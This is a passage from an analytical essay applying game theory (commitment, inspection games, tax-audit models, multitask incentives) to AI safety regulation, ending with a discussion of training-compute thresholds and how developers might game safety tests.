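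The regulator must also care enough about the future. The discount factor δ is how much it values the next period relative to the current one. Suppose each period is worth 4 to the regulator once developers stop believing it. Under the risk limit with poor signs, a regulator that loses trust then loses 8.5 − 4 = 4.5 per period, starting in the next period. If trust never returns, these losses add up to 4.5 × δ/(1 − δ). This total must reach 7.5, so δ must be at least 0.625. For the public test, the total is 5 × δ/(1 − δ) and only has to reach 3, so δ must be at least 0.375.

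| Standard | Value with commitment | Value without commitment | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit, poor signs | 10 | 8.5 | 0.625 |
| Risk limit, good signs | 10 | 9.57 | 0.435 |
| Public test | 9 | 9 | 0.375 |

These thresholds may be harder to meet than they look, because officials leave office. People don't ordinarily discount next year by 60%, but an official who has an even chance of being in the job next period, and who doesn't care what happens after leaving, has a discount factor of at most 0.5. Such an official could sustain the public test but not the risk limit with poor signs.

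If the regulator were more patient, developers would not have to withdraw trust permanently to keep it honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, withdrawing trust for two periods after each bad sign is enough under the risk limit with poor signs. Trust would then last five periods on average before being lost for two, even though the regulator never grants a waiver while developers trust it.

Publishing enforcement records late could do better than either standard in the table. Suppose the regulator applies the strict risk limit and must accurately reveal each decision one period later. Developers can then ignore bad signs and wait for the records, so there is no undeserved punishment and the regulator keeps the full 10. A dishonest regulator could grant two waivers before anyone found out, gaining 3 each time, so the discount factor must be at least 0.58 to deter this. With a delay of four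 periods, the minimum rises to 0.80. An accurate record that arrives a year late may therefore be worth more than immediate but ambiguous news, at least to a regulator that expects to remain in place for some time.

### Who would punish the regulator?

The example assumes that a regulator suffers when developers stop believing its promises. This harm can arise without anyone intending it. As in Kleit's model, developers who expect waivers prepare too little and therefore get them, which leaves a regulator that cares about safety worse off.

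Losing trust hardly hurts a regulator that cares little about safety. If the loss of trust reduced its value to 8 per period instead of 4, the regulator would need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to sustain the public test and about 0.94 to sustain the risk limit with poor signs. Observable enforcement therefore works best on a regulator that wants safety but finds each waiver tempting.

A bigger difference between wage-setters and developers is that wage-setters in the monetary model dislike inflation too, so everybody prefers the equilibrium in which they trust the bank. Developers may prefer the equilibrium in which nobody trusts the regulator, because it saves them money. They then have a reason to treat every ambiguous sign as proof of weakness, and no reason to help restore the regulator's reputation. This undermines any prediction that developers and the regulator will reach the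 best equilibrium, which is the only one the theorem ranks.

Some developers would prefer a regulator whose promises they could believe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari point out in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that when a pair of safety floors makes both companies better off, the companies would be willing to pay for the rule. In the previous section's simplified example, they would together pay up to 0.72. They suggest that developers might even seek out such regulation. But a developer has this motive only if the rule also binds the companies whose safety work it depends on, and it would still like a private waiver.

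Private waivers also differ from money growth because the developer that receives one always knows about it. That developer can infer that the regulator is weak, while the others still trust it. Suppose there are five developers, each one's trust is worth 1 per period to the regulator, and the regulator gains a total of 3 by granting one of them a waiver. If the waiver is secret, the regulator loses only that developer's trust, so it will refuse to grant the waiver only if its discount factor is at least 0.75. If the waiver is public, it loses the trust of all five, and a discount factor of 0.375 is enough.

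Outsiders can punish the regulator more directly. Voters may blame a minister, a legislature may cut an agency's budget, and a foreign regulator may stop accepting its approvals. If a public waiver brought an immediate penalty of 2, the regulator's gain from the waiver would fall from 3 to 1, and it could sustain the public test with a discount factor of only 0.17. But outsiders can only react to waivers they know about, and some may approve of them. A minister who lets a popular company release a popular product could well gain votes, which would increase the temptation to grant a waiver.

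### When developers hide information

The calculations so far ignore that many bad signs come from developers, who can suppress them. Suppose developers hide half of all bad signs, whether or not the regulator has waived the risk limit. The chance of a visible bad sign then falls from 0.2 to 0.1 without a waiver and from 0.6 to 0.3 after one. A visible sign is still three times as likely after a waiver, so the limit can still sustain a value of 8.5. But because there are fewer visible signs, the regulator now has to lose 15 instead of 7.5 after each one, and the discount factor it needs rises from 0.625 to 0.77.

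Selective hiding is much worse. A developer that has received a waiver has more to hide than one that has complied, and the regulator does not want to expose it. If developers with waivers hide half of their bad signs and the others hide none, the chances become 0.2 and 0.3. The value that the risk limit can sustain then falls to 10 − 6 = 4, which is what the regulator gets when nobody trusts it, so no amount of patience would make the limit work. Wage-setters in the monetary model have no similar reason to help the bank hide a surprise, so the case for visible standards may be stronger for AI than for money. Inspections could uncover some of what developers hide, but they cost money and the regulator must be willing to carry them out.

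Hidden information also affects what a rule should punish. Halac and Yared (2018), in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, analysed a rule-maker facing a better-informed agent who wants to go further than the rule-maker would like, as a developer does if it wants to release more powerful models than the public would choose. The rule-maker can punish the agent for its visible actions or for the results. They compare this to the choice in environmental policy between telling firms which equipment to use and limiting their emissions. Punishment hurts the rule-maker too, as taking a model off the market would hurt its users.

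If the agent can predict results perfectly, a rule about results is best, because the agent can meet the target and the rule-maker never has to punish it. If the agent has no special knowledge, a rule about actions is best, because a rule about results would sometimes punish the agent for bad luck. Between these extremes, rules about results are better only if the agent's information is precise enough. It must be more precise if the agent's goals differ more from the rule-maker's or if the worst available punishment is milder.

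Developers know more about their models than the regulator does, but this favours rules about results only if they can predict harm accurately, and nobody can predict very precisely whether a model will help someone cause mass casualties. Competition also pushes developers to release sooner than the public might like, and no fine could match the damage from a catastrophe. Halac and Yared assume that the rule-maker will carry out its punishments, so all of this favours rules about visible actions even for a regulator that can commit.

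Halac and Yared's model can also describe a legislature that oversees a regulator. In the published version (2022), the central bank is the agent, and rules about results become less attractive as the bank's commitment problem becomes more severe. By analogy, a legislature that worries about a lenient regulator should probably judge it more by its visible actions, such as the inspections it completes and the penalties it imposes, than by whether an accident has happened yet.

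The best rule in the model combines the two approaches. It always allows actions below a lower limit, always punishes those above an upper limit, and allows those in between if the result is good. An AI rule built this way might let a developer exceed a published limit as long as its incident record stayed clean. But a clean record is weak evidence of the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, so this would work better for harms that happen often enough to be counted.

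### Openness about aims

Transparency can also mean that a regulator is open about its aims, for example by publishing how it weighs safety against innovation. Frankel and Kartik (2015) found in *What Kind of Transparency?* that this openness may not help and can do harm.

In their model, a central bank again wants to surprise people with inflation, but now it alone knows how much inflation it is aiming for and whether a technical shock has changed how its policy affects inflation. People see the policy and try to infer the reason for it. If the bank loosens its policy, it may be responding harmlessly to a shock, or it may have decided to tolerate more inflation.

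If everybody knows the bank's target, they put any loosening down to a shock. Their expectations don't rise, and the bank can surprise them cheaply, so its temptation is strong. If the target is uncertain, people suspect that the bank has become more tolerant of inflation. Their expectations rise with every loosening, which makes a surprise less rewarding. The excess inflation that results is

γ × (variance of the shock) ÷ (variance of the shock + variance of the target),

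where γ measures how much the bank wants extra output. Take γ = 2 and let each source of uncertainty have a variance of 1.

| What people know | Excess inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and the shock | 0 | 0 |
| Only the policy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only a blurred view of the policy | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| The policy and the target | 2 | 2 |

In Frankel and Kartik's model, keeping the target secret helps the bank, but making its actions harder to see makes matters worse. Atkeson and colleagues also find that visible actions are valuable, but for a different reason. In their model, everyone knows what the bank wants, and visibility helps because people can respond in later periods. Frankel and Kartik's model has only one period, and visibility helps because people can learn something about the bank's target from its policy.

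When a safety regulator relaxes a rule for one model, it may have seen evidence that the model is safer than it feared, or it may have started to care less about safety. If its priorities are well known and set out in detail, developers will assume that it is responding to evidence, and it will lose little trust if it grants a waiver for convenience. If its priorities are unclear, a waiver will raise more suspicion, so the regulator will be more careful about granting one. Publishing the evidence behind each waiver would help in either case, because developers could judge whether it justified the decision.

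There are several reasons not to make too much of this. Secrecy about aims is a second-best remedy that would not help a bank that could commit, and it makes policy harder to predict. When Frankel and Kartik assumed that the bank wanted a particular level of output instead of as much as possible, some uncertainty about the target helped only if the temptation was strong compared with the uncertainty about shocks, and partial openness could be best. The timing also fits AI badly. People in their model see the policy before they form their expectations, but developers have to invest in safety long before they learn whether the regulator will enforce its standard, so a waiver can only influence what they do next time.

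In *What kind of central bank competence?*, the published version, Frankel and Kartik (2018) shifted the question to how much the bank should know. More private knowledge of shocks lets the bank respond to them better, but it also makes people more willing to believe that a shock explains whatever the bank does. If the temptation is strong enough, a bank that knows less can do better. Deliberately keeping a safety regulator ignorant would be perverse, because it has so much to learn about the models it regulates. But confidential audits give it private evidence that it can cite to excuse a waiver. Publishing the main findings would remove that excuse without reducing the regulator's expertise.

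## What inspection achieves when nobody can promise to inspect

Suppose a regulator announces a programme of audits and developers believe it. They obey the standard, the auditors find nothing, and before long an official asks why the government is paying for audits. Developers can foresee this, so they may doubt from the start that the regulator will carry them out.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game. Suppose a developer gains 10 by cutting a corner, such as skipping some safety tests before a release, but loses 40 if the regulator inspects. An inspection costs the regulator 2, and catching a violation is worth 8 to it. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

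| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cuts the corner** | Developer −40, regulator 6 | Developer 10, regulator 0 |
| **Developer complies** | Developer 0, regulator −2 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the only equilibrium is one in which the regulator and the developer are both unpredictable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, and inspecting becomes a waste of money. If the regulator never inspects, the developer does not comply, and inspecting becomes worthwhile.

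In that equilibrium, the regulator inspects just often enough to leave the developer indifferent. If q is the chance of an inspection, cutting the corner brings the developer 10(1 − q) − 40q on average, which is zero when q = 10/50, or 20%. The developer cuts the corner just often enough to leave the regulator indifferent. If p is the chance of a violation, inspecting brings the regulator 8p − 2 on average, which is zero when p = 2/8, or 25%. Nobody has to choose at random, because with many developers or many corners to cut, the 25% can be the share of cases in which somebody cheats.

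In general, the inspection rate is the developer's gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss, and the violation rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the value of a catch. Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If the government doubles the developer's loss to 80, the regulator inspects in only 10/90 of cases, or 11%. This saves the regulator money, but safety doesn't improve because violations stay at 25%.

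*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same result, usually called the "paradox of penalties", for a game between a "solver" and an auditor. In the laboratory experiments it summarizes, inspectors do inspect less when the punishment rises, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the theory predicts. Heavier fines therefore probably deter some violations, although laboratory volunteers may fear a fine more than a company with a legal department does.

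### What a promise would be worth

Suppose the regulator could commit to inspecting 21% of cases, whatever developers do. A developer that cut the corner would then lose 0.5 on average (7.9 − 8.4), so it would always comply. The inspections would cost the regulator 0.42 per case. Without the promise, if the 8 represents harm that a catch prevents, the regulator loses 2 per case on average. Almost the same inspection rate gives a far better result when developers know that the regulator will stick to it.

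An inspector may also have only a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that if such an inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the other side will comply for as long as any inspections remain. A regulator that uses up its inspections early should presumably expect violations afterwards.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a regulator was keeping a promise to inspect at random. If five developers each faced an independent 21% chance of inspection every year, an honest regulator would inspect nobody in about 31% of years. A regulator that had secretly stopped inspecting would look the same in those years. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) makes a related point about courts, which find it especially hard to verify a breach when the promise involved chance. A promise to inspect every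 model above a published threshold is much easier to check.

### Two standards compared

Suppose the regulator can now choose between two standards. The numbers here are new and also invented. A limit on risk removes 10 units of risk when the developer obeys it, but the regulator must spend 6 on experts to verify compliance. A fixed test removes 6 units, but the regulator can rerun it for 1. The developer's gain and loss are the same as before, and catching a violation is still worth 8 to the regulator.

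| | Risk limit | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if the developer obeys | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of an inspection | 6 | 1 |
| Violation rate without commitment | 75% | 12.5% |
| Risk removed by compliance without commitment | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| Risk removed by compliance with commitment | 10 | 6 |

A regulator that can commit to inspecting should choose the risk limit. It would have to inspect just over 20% of cases under either standard, so the risk limit's costlier inspections would raise its total inspection costs by only about 1. A regulator that cannot commit removes more than twice as much risk with the fixed test as with the risk limit, even though the test is less stringent.

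This reversal depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot.

One assumption is that a catch is worth 8 under both standards. If it were worth as much as the risk involved, the violation rate would be 60% under the risk limit and 16.7% under the fixed test. Compliance would remove 4 units of risk under the limit and 5 under the fixed test, so the fixed test would still do better, but only narrowly. The table also leaves out the effect of repairing violations that inspectors catch. If developers also had to repair those, each standard would remove exactly 5.2 units, but inspections would cost 1.2 under the risk limit and only 0.2 under the fixed test.

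Let R be the risk that a standard removes and c the cost of verifying it, in the same units. With both changes, the standard is worth R − c without commitment, so the regulator is no better off than if it had inspected everyone. With commitment, the standard is worth about R − 0.2c. A regulator that cannot commit should therefore accept a standard that costs more to verify only if the extra safety exceeds the full extra cost, while one that can commit needs the extra safety to exceed only about a fifth of that cost.

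The game also assumes that every inspection finds the truth and that every violation found is penalized. If inspectors overlook half of all violations, or the regulator waives half the penalties and gains nothing from those cases, an inspection of a cheating developer is worth 4 instead of 8. The violation rate under the fixed test then doubles to 25%. Under the risk limit, an inspection now costs more than it could ever bring in, so the regulator stops inspecting and every developer cheats. Inspectors are also more likely to overlook a violation when they judge risk than when they rerun a test, so the risk limit compares even less favorably with the fixed test.

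The most important assumption is the value of a catch. If a catch were worth 80 to the regulator, the violation rates would be 7.5% and 1.25%, and the risk limit would remove 9.25 units against about 5.9 for the test. The risk limit does better than the test whenever a catch is worth more than 13.5. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill thousands of people might conclude that the regulator's inability to commit doesn't matter, because a regulator would always want to inspect when so much is at stake.

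But this number measures what catching a violation is worth to the regulator, which may be far less than its value to the public. An official who discovers that a leading national company has cut corners on safety gets a lawsuit, an angry minister and perhaps a delayed product that voters wanted. If no harm has occurred yet, few people will thank the official for preventing it.

### What economists learned from tax audits

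Most of the early work on this problem concerned income tax. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, modeled a tax authority that announces its audit policy in advance and must follow it. They found that auditing everyone who reports less than a certain income does at least as well as auditing at random.

*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 article in Caltech's magazine, explains why this is awkward in practice. People with high incomes report at least the cut-off figure to avoid an audit, so the authority audits only people who really do earn less and have no reason to lie. These audits bring in no extra money, but the authority must still carry them out, because otherwise people with high incomes would start reporting low ones.

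Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) argue in *The Tax Compliance Game* that taxpayers would not believe such an audit policy, because they can work out that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would do better to depart from it once tax returns have arrived. To rule out "empty threats", the IRS makes no promises in their model. Taxpayers file their returns, and the IRS then chooses the audits that bring in the most revenue after costs.

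The model also includes some taxpayers who always tell the truth, while the rest cheat when it pays. The share of potential cheats affects neither the number of audits nor the number of people who lie. The same is true in the inspection game. If 40% of developers always comply out of conviction, the other 60% cut corners in about 42% of cases, and the overall violation rate stays at 25%. The conscientious developers make inspections less rewarding for the regulator, so the others can cheat more often. Total violations fall only when fewer than a quarter of developers are willing to cheat, and at that point the regulator stops inspecting.

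If this carries over to AI, a few careful companies will not make the industry much more compliant overall, but the public still benefits if those companies build the most dangerous models.

In the 1980s, IRS computers compared each tax return with the wage reports that employers had filed, and sent any mismatch for audit. The Caltech article describes this as the closest thing the IRS had to a commitment, because everybody knew that under-reported wages would be detected. Louis Wilde, one of the economists, concluded that the government should "change the nature of the game" instead of fine-tuning it. An AI regulator might do something similar by comparing the training compute that developers declare with records from the companies that rent them the computers. That would work for a compute threshold, but no third party holds a record of how dangerous a model is.

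The IRS also ran about 50,000 random audits every two or three years to learn which returns to suspect, so the audits were useful even if most of the taxpayers were honest. AI inspections could be useful for the same reason. If an inspection teaches the regulator something worth 1, whatever the developer has done, the net cost of inspecting in the original game falls from 2 to 1, and violations fall from 25% to 12.5%. If the knowledge were worth more than 2, the regulator would want to inspect every time, and violations would stop without any promise to inspect. Since AI regulators have much to learn about the models, this may be one of their better reasons to keep inspecting.

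Reinganum and Wilde point out in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* that taxpayers, unlike most potential criminals, must first submit an account of their own behaviour, so it may be a mistake to treat them all as equally suspect. Laws that make AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents produce similar accounts. A regulator could use them to decide whom to inspect, although a developer with something to hide would write its plan to avoid inspection.

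### Designing rules for a regulator that cannot commit

A regulator that cannot promise to inspect can choose rules that give it a reason to inspect later. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a contract between a principal, such as a buyer, and a producer whose costs are private. Because the principal cannot commit to an audit, the contract has to give the producer a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. Under the best contract, some producers cheat, and the principal audits more often than it would if it could commit. A regulator that cannot commit may therefore inspect more often than one that can, with worse results.

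Ahmadzadeh separates a regulator's promises about standards from its promises about inspections. In his model, a regulator limits a firm's pollution without knowing how clean the firm's technology is. The regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals this, and the firm can shut down or leave if the limit is too strict.

If the regulator can commit to everything, it inspects some firms at random and encourages honesty by giving those that told the truth a looser limit than it would otherwise choose. But the regulator will not want to give this reward once it knows the truth, so the arrangement works only if it can commit in advance.

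A regulator that can commit to its standards but not to its inspections does as well as one that can commit to both but must inspect according to a fixed rule instead of at random. When a firm's report calls for inspection, the regulator's rules set a default limit so strict that, without an inspection, the firm would leave rather than accept it. The regulator would then get nothing, so it prefers to inspect. A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better and sometimes worse, because it has to inspect some dirty firms that it would rather have turned away without inspection.

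For AI, this suggests that a legislature should worry more about specifying what happens to uninspected models than about specifying the number of inspections. The analogy has weak points, because Ahmadzadeh assumes that an inspection reveals everything about the firm and that shutting a firm out gives the regulator a payoff of zero. A government might well consider losing a leading AI company much worse than that.

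Another option is to delegate the auditing. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) showed that, for tax audits, delegating to a manager with the right rewards can achieve as much as a promise to audit. However, *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless.

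### Paying regulators for what they catch

In the inspection game, violations fall when a catch becomes more valuable to the inspector, which is a reason to pay inspectors a bounty. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found that bounties can fail completely when AI companies can see how diligent their inspectors are.

In a proposed "regulatory market", the government sets safety targets and companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. In one model of this proposal, each private regulator first decides whether to be diligent, which means paying for good tools and staff. Companies observe this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Unsafe companies move faster and usually win the race to market. A diligent regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lazy one never does. Diligence costs 1, and the government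 pays 1.2 per company.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways of making that payment. A bounty goes only to regulators that catch an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that let unsafe behaviour slip through. Their formulas give these profits for the regulator:

| What the companies do | Bounty, diligent regulator | Bounty, lazy regulator | Vigilant incentive, diligent regulator | Vigilant incentive, lazy regulator |
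|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty of 1.2, the regulator does better in every row by being lazy, partly because the bounty is too small to cover the cost of diligence even against companies that never act safely. A bigger bounty would not fix the problem. With a bounty of 3, a diligent regulator would earn 0.8 from companies that never act safely, until those companies noticed its diligence and started acting safely. It would then have nobody to catch and would lose 1, so it would give up its expensive tools, and the companies would go back to acting unsafely.

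The inspection game leads to the opposite conclusion because its developers cannot see whether an inspection is coming. AI companies are probably somewhere in between. They will know how many engineers a regulator employs and what its tests can detect, but perhaps not when it will inspect a particular model.

Under the vigilant incentive, a diligent regulator earns more than a lazy one if companies act safely only when the regulator is diligent. The payment has to exceed the cost of diligence, so 1.2 is enough, but it would have to exceed 1.33 if lazy regulators caught half of unsafe companies by luck. Bova and colleagues then simulated regulators and companies that copy whoever is doing well. Many regulators became diligent, but not all, because once companies act safely out of habit, a lazy regulator earns 1.2 and a diligent one 0.2 (first row of the table). Regulators then slacken, and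 companies can eventually go back to unsafe development.

The scheme also needs a government that can discover what a private regulator missed and is willing to take back the money it paid. That requires the government to inspect too, and it may be no more willing to do so than the regulator was. Bova and colleagues say the government must be able to monitor companies on its own.

They also compare the market with a single government regulator, which deters more unsafe behaviour but also slows companies down when the risk is worth taking for society. The market therefore balances safety and speed better when nobody knows how large the risks are. But they assume that the government regulator always invests in high-quality detection, a commitment that real regulators may lack. They also do not model collusion, although they warn that companies may pay more to regulators they expect to be lenient.

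### What it costs to check an AI model

The cost of verification is central to the inspection game, and it is high for advanced AI. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments currently struggle to provide. They think agents make it harder to tell who is responsible under the EU's AI Act, which splits enforcement between national authorities and the European AI Office.

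One of the paper's examples shows why a single test may not be enough. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in its offices, and the business lost money. Months later, with better models and better supervision, it did much better. The same system then ran at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An inspector who had visited only Anthropic's offices would have misjudged the system. Testing in several settings would be more accurate, but it would also multiply the cost.

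Tests for the most serious dangers need scarce experts. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that current methods of judging whether a model would help somebody engineer a pathogen rely heavily on such people, which a large firm can manage but a smaller one may not be able to afford. The paper also gives examples of what oversight costs governments. California once considered a board to set standards for chatbots that act as children's companions, which would have cost an estimated $7.5 million to $15 million a year. US federal agencies took an average of 1,675 days to complete an environmental impact statement, according to a 2014 government report, at a cost of between $250,000 and $2 million. Neither example is an AI safety inspection, but developers would release several generations of models during a review that took four and a half years.

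O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. They think future systems will be able to attack other models in search of flaws, run safety tests, write transparency reports and file incident reports. Some of this work will be hard to automate. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, some tests need human participants, and software cannot shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Their argument is a forecast, and they acknowledge that companies selling compliance software have an interest in making large claims for it.

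In the inspection game, the effect on violations depends on whose costs fall. If cheaper compliance halves the developer's gain from cutting a corner, from 10 to 5, the regulator inspects in 11% of cases instead of 20%, and violations stay at 25%. They disappear only if compliance becomes so cheap that cutting the corner gains the developer nothing. If the regulator's inspection cost falls from 2 to 0.5, violations drop to about 6%. O'Keefe and Frazier write mainly about developers' compliance costs. They also expect regulators to automate some of their own work, but their examples are mostly drafting rules and answering companies' questions, and cheaper inspections would do more to reduce violations.

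Cheaper verification could also make the cruder standard the worse choice. In the comparison above, the risk limit becomes better than the fixed test once the cost of verifying the limit falls from 6 to below 3.8. Expecting AI to make expert judgement cheap is therefore a reason to be wary of writing today's crude tests into permanent law.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest timing the change with an "automatability trigger", under which a law would take effect only when software could do most of the work of complying with it. Their example, which uses placeholder figures, is a law against exporting the weights of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a tool existed that could identify the models it covered, with an error rate of at most 1% in either direction and a cost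 of at most $10,000 per model.

People would still need to check the results of a tool that accurate, because if two in every hundred models were dangerous enough for the law to cover, about a third of the models the tool flagged would be false alarms. The proposal does require a readable summary for human reviewers. O'Keefe and Frazier also concede that the dangerous abilities might arrive before the tools, in which case the law would take effect too late.

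The trigger has its own commitment problem, because the Secretary would decide "in their reasonable discretion" whether a tool was good enough. A Secretary who did not want the law to take effect could keep finding fault with the tools. If the government had to publish each tool's error rates and price, outsiders could at least see when the conditions had been met.

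## How developers can pass a test without becoming safer

Suppose a government has a cheap and accurate testing tool. Developers will know what it measures, and once a release depends on the result, they will work to improve that result. Some of this work may not make anyone safer, and some may take effort away from safety work that no test covers. This is the most serious argument against choosing a standard on the grounds that compliance can be checked.

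### How a reward draws effort away

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills tested in standardised exams. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model that shows when the opponents are right.

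In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task, and the measurement is exact. The best reward for a unit of measured work is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × s,

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured work is worth to the employer, and s is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. If the measurement is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the best reward is weaker still.

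A homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time but may not be able to judge whether the builder was careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if a careless job is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, because any bonus would lead the builder to focus entirely on speed. This assumes that the builder will do some work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to divide it between speed and care.

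Applying this to AI is an inference that treats the regulator as the employer and permission to release a model as the reward. Suppose a developer's safety team spends 10 weeks on each model even without a rule. It spends 2 weeks preparing for a public test, which adds 1 unit of safety per week, and 8 weeks looking for dangers nobody has listed yet, which adds 3 units per week. The regulator then sets a pass mark that takes 7 weeks of preparation to reach.

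| | Weeks on the test | Weeks looking for new dangers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| Standard, no new staff | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Standard, new staff for half the extra work | 7 | 5.5 | 23.5 |
| Standard, new staff for all the extra work | 7 | 8 | 31 |

The test score improves in all three cases with a standard, but safety improves only in the last. The standard improves safety if less than a third of the extra test work is diverted from the search for new dangers. The formula gives the same threshold when B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 3. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a developer may struggle to hire enough of them.

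A developer that would otherwise do nothing has no useful work to neglect, so the standard raises its safety from 0 to 7. If five developers were each either idle or like the one in the table, and none hired anybody, the standard would raise total safety only if at least three were idle. Even then, overall risk could rise if the careful developers build the most dangerous models.

Credible enforcement makes the problem worse. If developers expected the regulator to waive the pass mark, the careful developer would carry on as before and safety would stay at 26. How much this matters depends on how large an advantage the visible standard had. In the earlier monetary-theory example, the public test had a value of 9 against 8.5 for the risk limit, so losing 6% of its value would erase the lead. In the inspection game, the fixed test removed 5.25 units of risk against 2.5 for the alternative,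 so it could lose half of its value and still do better.

### Gaming and drift

The developer in the table is honest, and its test preparation does some good. Gaming, by contrast, improves the measured quantity without improving safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher whose school caught her giving test answers to her geography students to improve her own rating. An AI developer could do much the same by training a model on the test questions. Some carmakers have gamed their emissions tests, and some banks have gamed their risk models.

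A rule can also fail because the world changes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, gives an example of each kind of failure. In one, the Soviet Union got around a 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" by developing a missile that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit. The United States could see what the Soviet Union was doing, but the missile did not break the treaty.

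The other example is a 1992 American law that required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. Congress expected people to use digital tape recorders. The law's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive, so a court found that the law did not cover an early MP3 player.

LawAI does not rule out proxies. A speed limit is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive dangerously without speeding. But speed limits work partly because the danger of driving at a given speed changes slowly, whereas the danger of an AI model trained with a given amount of compute changes quickly.

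### Training compute

Compute is easy to check. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers can estimate it before training and that the companies renting out the chips can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. One of their examples is Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 37,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide.

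Compute is also fairly hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it to get under a threshold generally ends up with a less capable and therefore probably less dangerous model. The bigger problem is that the level of danger associated with a given amount of compute changes over time.

Algorithms keep improving, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a factor of about 6. If matching a given model takes 10^26 operations today, it would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year if the factor is 6, and between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 across the wider range.

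| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A fixed compute budget yields more capability each year, but nobody knows the rate well enough to write it into a law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate directly, and its highest figure was 16 times its lowest. The largest training runs have also been growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. A fixed compute threshold may therefore keep covering the leading companies while missing smaller ones that reach last year's capabilities with less compute.

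Developers also add capability through post-training, the further training that follows the main run, known as pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. New post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training instead of $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to use more compute again for GPT-6, so GPT-5 may prove to be an exception.

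Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. That was reasonable in 2024, but post-training has since grown very quickly.

A training threshold also does not count the compute a model uses to answer a question. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculates from data on OpenAI's reasoning models that using 100 times as much compute per answer gives about the same gain as using 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. He expects most future gains from reinforcement learning to depend on using more compute per answer. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU's compute threshold does not cover compute at this stage, and suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model works longer on each answer.

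Regulators might try to monitor that compute too. Ansari examined 20 ways to do this and found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates.

The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only select models for closer examination, not determine which safeguards a developer needs. This seems right as far as it goes, but a threshold that misses a dangerous model leaves it unexamined, which is worse than examining a harmless model unnecessarily.

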